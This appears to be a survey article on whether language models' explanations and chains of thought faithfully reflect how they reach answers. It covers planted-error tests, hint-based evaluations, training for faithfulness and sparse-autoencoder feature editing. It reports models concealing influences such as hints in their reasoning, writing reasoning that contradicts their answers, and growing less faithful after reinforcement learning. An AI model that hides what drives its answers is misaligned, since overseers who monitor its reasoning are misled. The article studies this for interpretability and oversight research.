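A model's own explanations were consistently better than those written by another model, even a stronger one. The researchers took this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. But the other models' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit without access to the first model's workings, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Some of these substitutes may have been accurate, since different models may decide in similar ways.

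The averages also obscure serious failures: between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where they produced 6% of the possible improvement, and most on diabetes, where they produced 43%.

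People can therefore learn something from a model's explanation about roughly how it treats similar cases, but a doctor who needs to know whether one particular explanation is true gets much less assurance. Successful prediction also does not prove that the stated reason caused the answer, as the earlier example of the bank's postcode model illustrates. The researchers cautioned that an average may not be enough where safety is critical, and that their models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons.

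### Objections to the tests

In a position paper of July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Most of these tests alter the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. This assumes that a model gives stable answers, and language models often don't. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A changed answer may therefore have nothing to do with the feature the tester altered.

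An unchanged answer can be hard to interpret too. Language models may still label a review positive or negative after someone deletes every word that expresses an opinion, because they fall back on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues accepted that if the explanation had named the deleted words, the unchanged answer may itself be a sign of unfaithfulness. For the same reason, the objection does not undermine Lakkaraju's example of the doctors.

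Researchers can account for unstable answers by measuring the instability separately. Suppose harmless rewording changes a model's answer in 10% of runs, and changing the patient's age changes it in 12%. Age then has little effect, although a single run might have suggested otherwise. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran a related check on two models, collecting many answers to each question. Because Qwen3-32B's answers vary randomly, even a perfect predictor would have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement. The explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

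Herrewijnen and colleagues also argued that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so it is unlikely to report that process by introspection. The small advantage of models' own explanations is some evidence against the strongest form of this claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, but insisted that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check those arguments against the patient's records, so it matters less whether they describe the model's own reasoning. This wouldn't help a rejected loan applicant who needs to know what actually counted against them.

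### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Agarwal and colleagues suggested training models on examples whose explanations follow correct reasoning. Such training could make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful, because the model may reach its answers differently. Two later studies instead built the training examples or rewards from the model's own behaviour.

In December 2025, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka reported experiments on two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. Then they trained the model to name that word, to blank it out, or to replace it so that the answer would change. They counted an explanation as faithful if the edit it implied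 changed the answer. The table shows the share of faithful explanations when the models judged whether short texts were positive or negative.

| Type of explanation | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12% | 30% | 14% | 26% |
| Blank it out | 10% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Replace it | 17% | 24% | 30% | 60% |

Across three tasks, the share rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. Training on one type of explanation also improved the others, so the models had learned more than a format. Most of the shares are still low, partly because the test is strict. Even when the researchers blanked out the words they had picked for training, the answer changed only about a third of the time, because other words in a text often support the same answer.

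*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to explain their answers faithfully. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" and ask again. If the model now says Jordan wanted credit, its explanation should mention "secretly". If its answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The model gets a reward of 1 when its explanation follows this rule and 0 otherwise.

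They measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of those and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66 for Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and to as much as 0.69 on tasks the models hadn't trained on. The researchers looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward, for instance by copying large parts of the question, and found none.

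A second experiment tested whether models could predict an influence on their answers and, separately, whether they would disclose it. Ordinary training on labelled examples enabled the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, with a correlation of over 0.66, but they still often failed to mention those insertions in their explanations. Disclosure reached a similar level only with reinforcement learning.

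The improvement didn't transfer well to other kinds of influence. Cheah and colleagues inserted either a user's opinion or random words. Training on random words helped Llama somewhat with opinions, but training on opinions didn't help it with random words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A model trained to disclose the influences in its training examples might therefore still fail to disclose others. The method also requires someone to insert the influence first, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for.

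### Language models as explainers of other models

A language model can also explain a separate classifier, such as a lender's. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Explainers* (2023), first titled *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* They gave GPT-4 a classifier's outputs for 16 perturbed copies of a record and asked which features mattered most. Their example prompts call the features A to F, so GPT-4 couldn't guess from the names that income matters for a loan. In one version of the prompt, they told it only to think about the question, and in another to score each feature in turn and keep a running ranking.

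On tabular data, GPT-4's feature rankings scored higher than those of SHAP and Gradient×Input, and about as high as LIME's when both had 16 perturbations. The comparison with SHAP means little, because the tests came from OpenXAI and favour methods that describe the effect of small changes. The comparison with LIME is fairer, but LIME normally uses many more perturbations. With 1,000, it recovered a logistic regression's most important features almost perfectly, which GPT-4 did not do. On Amazon product reviews, GPT-4 did slightly better than LIME with 16 perturbations but worse than LIME with its usual number.

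Kroeger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 some records with explanations from an existing method, then asked it to explain a new record. With as few as four examples, GPT-4 matched the method's faithfulness scores. This is unsurprising for a logistic regression, because the coefficients are the same for every record and GPT-4 could do well by copying the ranking in the examples.

TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, gives the language model a much smaller role. It is meant to let people without programming skills question a classifier. A user might ask how important body mass index is for patients over 30. The language model only translates the question into a command, so it can misunderstand the question but can't invent a result. Ordinary software then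 runs the command on the classifier and puts the result into a prewritten sentence.

When a user asks which features are important, the program runs LIME with four different settings, as well as Kernel SHAP. It adds noise to the features each explanation ranks highest and uses the explanation whose top features change the output most. This saves the user from choosing between conflicting explanations, but it also determines, without the user knowing, which question the explanation answers.

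The researchers compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in the field. Each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes classifier, five with each tool.

| Measure | Healthcare workers: dashboard | Healthcare workers: TalkToModel | Machine-learning group: dashboard | Machine-learning group: TalkToModel |
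|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 75% | 86% | 74% | 94% |
| Correct among those answered | 66% | 92% | 63% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 159 to 76 seconds. Among healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One member of that group preferred to look at the data directly.

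These are large improvements in finding information, but they don't make the information more accurate. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction, and the answer counted as correct was whatever the explanation method reported. If a lender had built its classifier to make LIME and SHAP give wrong explanations, TalkToModel would have helped people find those explanations faster.

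### Explanations that improve a model's answers

Explanations can also help a language model when included in its prompt. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced AMPLIFY in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*. The method finds questions that a large model got wrong and uses gradients from a much smaller model, such as GPT-2, to pick out the five words that most support the correct answer. It then adds these questions to the large model's prompt as worked examples, each with a sentence that lists the five words as important clues.

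Compared with plain examples, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to 92% on a sarcasm test and from 58% to 76% on questions about causes. The abstract reports improvements of about 10% to 25%, but accuracy on a set of commonsense questions rose only from 76% to 78%. The explanations describe GPT-2 and point towards answers that GPT-3.5 had missed, so the gains show that the explanations are good hints, not that they describe GPT-3.5 faithfully.

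In August 2026, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues examined this difference in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* They put explanations from several sources into the prompts of four models and measured accuracy on six sets of questions. Explanations by a separate language model were often the most useful. On the sarcasm test, average accuracy was 59% with examples alone, 56% with the models' own explanations and 81% with explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. On school mathematics, asking the models to reason step by step worked better than adding any kind of explanation.

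Choosing the most faithful self-explanations raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point compared with a random choice, under either of two measures of faithfulness. Choosing the least faithful ones lowered it by about four points, but under one measure the whole drop came from the mathematics questions, and accuracy on the other five question sets rose by an average of nearly three points.

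About half of the explanations were faithful by one measure and unfaithful by the other. Some of that conflict may come from the definitions, because one measure labelled only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful, whatever their absolute quality. The experiment also reveals little about whether a faithful account of a model's own decision would make a better hint, because the explanations justify answers that the models had not originally given. The examples were questions that the models had answered wrongly, so Dhaini and colleagues gave them the correct answers and had them write new explanations.

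## Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A chain of thought could have caused a model's answer because the model writes it first, whereas an explanation written after the answer could not. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text it has already written becomes part of the input for the next token. Written reasoning can therefore work as memory. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the model can carry out while producing one token, some intermediate result has to pass through the text.

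Writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't make it the cause of the answer. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application because of the postcode. It could write three sentences about income and debt before the word "reject" and would have made the same recommendation without them. Turpin and colleagues (2023) raised the question by reordering the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the answer was always A. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this pattern heavily influenced the models' reasoning, but that the models systematically failed to mention it.

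*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. It may justify an answer the model had already reached. The model may need to write the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe the computation it performs while writing them. Or the choice or order of words may carry information that a reader wouldn't notice. No single test detects all three, but most tests make a change, such as cutting the reasoning short, rewording it or altering a step, and check whether the answer changes.

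### Attempts to make reasoning more faithful

Ley and colleagues, who belong to Lakkaraju's group, tried three ways of making chains of thought more faithful. They measured faithfulness by early answering, a test that Lanham and colleagues had proposed in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The tester gives the model only the beginning of its own reasoning, asks for an answer, and repeats this with more and more of the reasoning. If p(s) is the probability of the model's final answer after a fraction *s* of the reasoning, the score is

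1 − ∫₀¹ p(s) ds

Suppose the reasoning has four steps, and the probability of the final answer is 0.2 before the first step, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1 after successive steps. The average is about 0.5, and so is the score. A model that has memorised the value of 5! gives 120 with near certainty before any steps, so it scores close to 0.

A low faithfulness score means that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is false. GPT-4 was as accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without a chain of thought as with one, so its score there was low by definition. More capable models can answer more questions without writing anything down, which probably explains why GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three models in the study but had poor faithfulness scores, and why Lanham and colleagues found that smaller models often reason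 more faithfully than larger ones.

The approach that needed the least computation was to put worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer. The models wrote the reasoning, and the researchers chose the examples either at random or by faithfulness score. Adding the examples raised faithfulness in almost every test, usually by more when the examples were more faithful, but accuracy often fell.

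They also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B on such examples. The table shows GPT-3.5's results, including those on AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). Each cell gives accuracy and then faithfulness, both from 0 to 1.

| Training examples | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.47, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.30 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.83, 0.35 |
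| All of the model's own reasoning | 0.57, 0.62 | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.65, 0.29 |
| Only its most faithful reasoning | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.43, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.32 |

The uncertainty is about 0.05 for accuracy and 0.03 for faithfulness, so the only clear gain from training on reasoning is on LogiQA. Training on the most faithful examples there worked hardly better than training on unselected ones (0.51 against 0.49), so the gain seems to come from training on reasoning of any kind. Llama became more faithful on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy fell by about 20%.

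The third approach, activation editing, changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers trained a simple classifier for each of Llama's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to predict from the head's activity whether the reasoning would be more faithful than average. They then pushed the activity of the two, four or eight heads whose classifiers predicted best in the direction associated with faithful reasoning. No setting improved both accuracy and faithfulness, and the best choice of heads and strength differed between datasets. A classifier can detect a pattern that accompanies faithful reasoning but doesn't cause it.

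Ley and colleagues concluded that faithful reasoning would need fundamentally new methods. Lakkaraju's publication list records that OpenAI's system card for o1, the company's report on its tests of that early reasoning model, highlighted the study. The result covers three older models and one measure, and later researchers, including Cheah and colleagues, have trained for faithfulness more directly. Another such method, *LIFT* (2025), replaces one step of the reasoning with a false statement and scores the step by

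log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

where *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *r* the original reasoning and *r′* the altered version. If the change cuts the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The model then trains to make its answers depend more on the steps. A model that depends on every step will also follow its own mistakes, so such training could make reasoning more faithful and answers worse.

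### Thinking drafts

A reasoning model, such as o1 or DeepSeek-R1, writes a thinking draft before it gives its answer. The draft is longer and less orderly than an ordinary chain of thought because the model may try an approach, abandon it and go back to an earlier idea. The model may then write a short explanation along with the answer. Anyone who reads the draft to understand the answer assumes that the draft's steps led to its conclusion and that this conclusion led to the answer.

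Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*. In their terms, a draft has "intra-draft faithfulness" if its conclusion depends on all the steps before it, including any that the model explicitly corrects. It has "draft-to-answer faithfulness" if the answer agrees with the draft's conclusion and doesn't depend on new reasoning in the answer stage.

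To test intra-draft faithfulness, the researchers inserted a misleading step into a model's draft and let the model continue from there. In one case, QwQ had to choose a percentage of children aged 13 to 15 from four options, and in its original draft it chose "B) 19%". The inserted step listed the options again but moved 19% to C. To continue faithfully, QwQ could either point out that the new list was wrong and conclude B, or accept the list and conclude C. Instead, it concluded "B) 19%" again without mentioning the change. The researchers counted the draft as unfaithful because the inserted step had no visible effect.

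Other inserted steps changed the content of an option so that it was no longer correct. The researchers wrote each step in two styles, one in which the model appeared to continue its reasoning and one in which it appeared to interrupt itself to announce a reliable outside correction. They inserted steps near the beginning, middle and end of each draft, and used another language model to judge whether the tested model had corrected or followed them.

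The questions came from GPQA, a set of 198 difficult graduate-level questions, and from 88 factual questions in MMLU, a broader and easier test. All six models are openly available. Four are versions of Qwen or Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two, QwQ and OR1, each have 32 billion parameters, and their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. The scores below come from tests in which the models continued drafts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. In a separate test, they continued their own drafts.

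| Model | Intra-draft faithfulness: GPQA, MMLU | Draft reliance: GPQA, MMLU | Draft-answer consistency: GPQA, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 46%, 57% | 49%, 80% | 40%, 78% |
| R1-8B | 46%, 49% | 68%, 78% | 44%, 57% |
| R1-14B | 55%, 65% | 71%, 93% | 46%, 65% |
| R1-32B | 58%, 68% | 67%, 95% | 41%, 82% |
| QwQ | 58%, 66% | 84%, 86% | 20%, 13% |
| OR1 | 56%, 68% | 67%, 78% | 30%, 50% |

Larger models had higher intra-draft scores, and reinforcement learning made little difference to the scores. In 21 of the 24 comparisons, steps that announced a correction scored higher than steps that carried on. For QwQ on GPQA, for instance, the score for moved options was 69% with an announced correction and 40% without one. Xiong and colleagues suggested that backtracking makes a model re-examine its reasoning. But only one of the two styles cites a reliable outside source, and that alone might make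 a model give the step more weight.

The last two columns show the two scores for draft-to-answer faithfulness. The researchers kept the draft intact and added a wrong conclusion at the end, either as a bare statement or with a plausible argument by GPT-4o-mini. The model then answered twice, once immediately and once after writing an explanation. Draft reliance is how often these two answers were the same. Draft-answer consistency is how often the answer matched the added conclusion, averaged over both ways of answering.

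Models often do more than summarize their draft reasoning when they write an answer. In one example, a draft about Tunisia ended with an added conclusion that the answer was B. QwQ answered B when it had to reply immediately, but A when it first wrote an explanation, which cited a survey. On GPQA, the immediate answer differed from the one given after an explanation in about 30% of cases for most models.

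QwQ's scores show why "draft reliance" is a poor name for what it measures. QwQ usually gave the same answer with and without an explanation, but that answer seldom matched the added conclusion. A model that ignored its draft could score 100% on reliance if it always gave the same answer. Consistency is the more informative score, though it has problems of its own.

### Whether a model should follow a planted error

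Suppose a draft argues carefully for C over several pages, then ends with an unsupported sentence in favour of B. A good reasoner would answer C. That would count as a failure on the consistency score, even though C follows from nearly everything in the draft. Xiong and colleagues acknowledged that departing from a draft can improve accuracy, especially when the draft has correct intermediate conclusions but a wrong final one. They were more interested in whether someone could monitor or control a model through its draft than in whether its answers were right.

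The plausible arguments are a fairer test because they give the model a reason to change its answer. On GPQA, R1-32B's answers after an explanation matched a wrong conclusion in 43% of cases when a plausible argument supported it, and in 17% when it was given without one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 20% and 23%. The larger model seems to respond to the quality of the argument, as a model that uses its draft should. However, even a plausible argument is only one passage set against a long draft, so a model may reject it for good reasons.

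The same objection applies to the question QwQ was asked about children. The original options were still in the prompt, and B was still the right label for 19%, so the model may have been right to disregard the list. Under the researchers' definition, its error was doing so without acknowledging it. QwQ's response to a question about income is harder to defend. It explicitly rejected a false correction to the options but then changed its conclusion from C to B. Someone who read only the rejection would have expected the conclusion to stay the same.

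The inserted text may also be unlike what the model would write, and models may treat it differently for that reason. When the researchers used each model's own drafts instead of borrowed ones, average intra-draft scores changed by less than a tenth. Draft-answer consistency varied more. For R1-32B, it rose from 41% to 48% on GPQA but fell from 82% to 78% on MMLU. The planted steps were still the same stock sentences or came from another model, so this check covers only the drafts.

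Comparing R1-32B with OR1, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning, avoids some of these problems. Both models took the same tests. Consistency fell from 41% to 30% on GPQA and from 82% to 50% on MMLU after the extra training, which suggests that the training made the model less likely to adopt a conclusion from its draft. But OR1 also tended to repeat itself on MMLU, writing thousands of words or word fragments after the draft where R1-32B wrote about twenty, so a malfunction may partly explain the larger fall on that test.

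Text edits can also make reasoning look more faithful than it is. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with interventions on a model's internal activity. They gave small Qwen3 models made-up facts to look up in a chain of two to six steps and told them to write down each intermediate result. They then left the text unchanged but replaced the internal activity at one written result with activity from a run where that result was different. If the model used the result, its answer should change to one the researchers could work out in advance.

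For the 4-billion-parameter model, this happened in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they made the replacement at a random place. Replacing the underlying fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers as predicted, so the written steps accounted for most of the effect that the method could detect. Editing the text changed 88%, but some of the extra changes may have come from the model rereading an altered passage that it wouldn't otherwise have relied on.

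The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, depended on its written steps in 68% of cases for two-step problems but only 30% for six-step ones. Some models' answers thus depend heavily on written reasoning, at least on artificial problems that require every step. The result also means that a high score from text edits may overstate this dependence, while a low score may understate it because a model can have good reasons to reject a planted error.

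### Results from 2026

Han, Lee and Do (2026) used the same basic method as Xiong and colleagues in a larger test, *RFEval*, with 7,186 problems on seven tasks, such as mathematics, code and law. They had OpenAI's o3 write flawed reasoning for each problem, placed it at the start of a model's thinking, and let the model continue. They counted the result as faithful only if the planted reasoning changed the model's reasoning or answer, and both the original and new outputs were consistent from reasoning to answer. A model could change its position partway and still count as consistent only if it identified the flaw that made it do so.

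Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, with the most failures in mathematics and code. A model that explained the flaw but kept its original answer would fail under the formal definition because nothing had changed, though Xiong and colleagues would have counted it as faithful. But most of the failures were inconsistent outputs, such as reasoning that supported one answer and ended in another, which are harder to excuse. Accuracy was only weakly related to faithfulness after the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

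Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary training on examples tended to reduce faithfulness, even where accuracy did not fall. Rewarding only correct answers does not train a model to make its reasoning match them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without affecting accuracy. It also cites a comparison of 12 open models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with training method predicting the score better than model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found signs of the opposite trend in the training of Olmo 3. Both findings can be true, because an explanation may help an observer predict a model's behaviour even when the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

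Outside researchers can't easily run these interventions on the leading commercial models. Han, Lee and Do found that some providers check that nobody has altered the reasoning, and that models often treated reasoning inserted through an ordinary message as the user's own text. Outside researchers can still plant a hint in the question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited in the same survey of results on reasoning rigidity, reasoning models that used a hint revealed this in only 1% to 20% of cases.

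In July 2026, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reported that all 30 models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini, still followed hints. An automated research system from Redwood Research ran most of the experiment. The results showed that Anthropic was mistaken in several system cards, where it had since written that such tests no longer worked because its newer Claude models hardly used the hints. On 24% of the relevant questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a small square that marked the wrong option, although nothing in the prompt explained the square.

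Every model disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer on a second attempt without using the hint. After the researcher removed the questions where this had happened, the gap was still 19 points. A right hint may be easier to leave out because the model can write a valid argument for a right answer but not for a wrong one. If so, readers are most likely to miss a hint's influence when the answer is correct and the reasoning looks sound.

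Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 was fairly faithful, but the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most others and rarely mentioned the hints. The comparison is uncertain because the newest commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentions. The scores also depend on which model does the grading. From the same transcripts, Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

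Developers can examine the full reasoning, but they measure its faithfulness in different ways. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model does next, which is more a description of consistency than proof that the reasoning caused the behaviour. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman reported that Anthropic's latest audits still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra appeared to reason less faithfully than an earlier model in some situations. Google DeepMind has published research on faithfulness but doesn't systematically report it in its safety reports.

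None of the three companies publishes tests for all the ways reasoning can be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman recommended that developers do so for every major release, with scores from before and after the final stages of training. Such scores would show whether faithfulness declines after reinforcement learning in the largest commercial models, as researchers have found in open ones.

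## Features inside language models, tested by intervention and rewording

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its written reasoning. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and after each layer the token is represented by a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Reading these numbers one at a time reveals little, because a single number often varies with several unrelated concepts.

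A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a language model's activation as a few active features, each meant to stand for one concept. Lakkaraju's group edited these features to see whether the model's behaviour changed as their labels implied, and reworded the input to see whether the same features stayed active.

### From an activation to a labelled feature

SAEs are based on the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than its activations have numbers, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. The SAE encodes an activation *h* as a list of features *z*, then decodes the features into an approximation ĥ:

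z = φ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The matrices W and the constants b come from training, and φ sets most of the features to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to make this quantity small on average:

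‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features. A TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the *k* features with the highest scores.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and a TopK SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the features score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If *k* is 1, only the third feature is active, and decoding gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the activation exactly.

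The features have no names at this stage, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which the third feature is most active and labels it something like "references to coffee". An explanation based on SAE features can therefore fail because the reconstruction loses part of the activation or because the label doesn't fit the feature.

### Editing a feature to test its label

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) started from the premise that a correct explanation should let someone change the behaviour it describes. If a feature stands for references to Paris, strengthening it should make the model mention Paris more often. To test this, they encoded an activation as features, strengthened one, decoded the result and let the model continue from the edited activation.

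They compared four ways of finding features:

| Method | What a feature is | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Lens | One token in the model's vocabulary | No training |
| Tuned Lens | One token in the model's vocabulary | A learned linear adjustment |
| SAE | A learned direction that someone labels later | Large amounts of unlabelled text |
| Linear probe | A concept chosen in advance | Labelled examples |

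A language model multiplies its last activation by a matrix to score every possible next token. Logit Lens applies this matrix to an earlier activation, which shows which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The lens methods had no decoder, so the researchers built one from an approximate inverse of the matrix. They also tested prompting the model to talk about a concept, and adding a steering vector, which is the average difference between activations for texts with and without the concept.

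The experiments used GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The ten topics were words or names that a program could easily detect, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs that mention the topic after the edit. The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B rate each output's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. A stronger edit usually makes the topic appear more often but eventually reduces the text to repetition, so a fair comparison requires both measures.

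Logit Lens and Tuned Lens did best among the four methods, succeeding in about 50% and 60% of cases while keeping coherence within one point of the unedited model's average. SAEs and probes needed much larger edits to reach reasonable success rates. ReFT-r1, a supervised dictionary available only for Gemma, was competitive with the lenses. Prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of the internal edits.

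The test favours the lens methods because their features are tokens and success means that a particular word appears. Raising the feature for "coffee" is close to directly raising the probability that the model writes "coffee". On three broader concepts (religion, gendered language and French), no internal method worked consistently across features and models, and prompting was generally better. For example, one SAE edit for religion produced a question about whether the piano was "actually a Christian Muslim". Logit Lens couldn't be used for French.

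### What a failed edit shows

An edit can fail because a feature is mislabelled, and Bhalla and colleagues blamed the SAEs' weak results mainly on this. They found, for example, that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes stood for "beans" and "coffee beans", so strengthening it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time.

But a feature can also fail the test when its label is accurate, because the texts that activate a feature show when it is active, not how it affects the model's output. A feature might reliably detect mentions of coffee without making the model more likely to mention it. Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this distinction. The SAE edits pointed in almost entirely different directions from the lens edits, even when both succeeded, perhaps because SAE features represent earlier text while the lenses concern the next token.

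Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observing activations and outputs is generally not enough to determine the effect of an edit. In their simplest example, an activation contains two copies of the same number, and the output depends only on the second. The first copy predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. The same problem arose when an imaginary lender based its decisions on race, and a postcode that matched race perfectly predicted those decisions just as well.

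They also measured the difference in four pairs of models and SAEs. In one case, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Across many removals, predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because they used only the last token, so they often predicted no effect when a feature was active earlier, which the researchers counted as an error.

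A failed edit shows that a feature's label is not a reliable guide to controlling the model, but the label may still correctly describe what activates the feature. A tester could check this by trying the label on new texts, and could use gradients to see whether the model's output is sensitive to the feature. A successful edit does not prove that the explanation was faithful either. If editing along a direction makes a model write about coffee, the direction can have that effect, but the model may not have used it in its original answer.

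### Replacing one word with a synonym

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether features stay the same when the input changes. In the test closest to ordinary use, a language model produced 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The researchers then measured how many of the most active features stayed the same.

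| Model | Number of features in the SAE | Active features that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

If 60 features were active before the change, about 40 to 44 of them would still be among the top 60 afterwards, so an analyst who read the whole list would get a noticeably different account of nearly the same sentence. But the texts in the study were only 5 to 30 tokens long, so one word was a large part of the input.

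The researchers also tracked five individual features for each text, and none switched on or off. This is weak evidence that features are stable, because they tested for switching off with the most active features, which needed the largest drop, and for switching on with the least active, many of which may never be active on any text. The changes in the overall list probably came from weaker features, so an analyst would be safer relying on the strongest few. Even strong features are vulnerable to someone who wants to mislead the analyst, because Li and colleagues found that deliberately chosen changes to a single token could alter most of the features they targeted.

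Their theory assumes that a small edit causes a small change in meaning. In symbols,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′) ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

where *d* is the number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn *x* into *x′*, *c* is the difference in meaning, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Neither half fits language well. Changing "approved" to "refused" in a sentence about a loan reverses its meaning with a single edit. The right-hand side can allow for this if L₂ is large, but then it no longer guarantees that one edit changes the meaning only a little. The left-hand side fails for a paraphrase that changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning.

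To check the deliberate edits, the researchers trained probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. The share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the edits, so the model's own activations still contained that information. But a headline can remain about business while its meaning changes completely. The synonym test is less open to this objection, though even synonyms differ in tone, and a feature that stands for a particular word should switch off when that word disappears.

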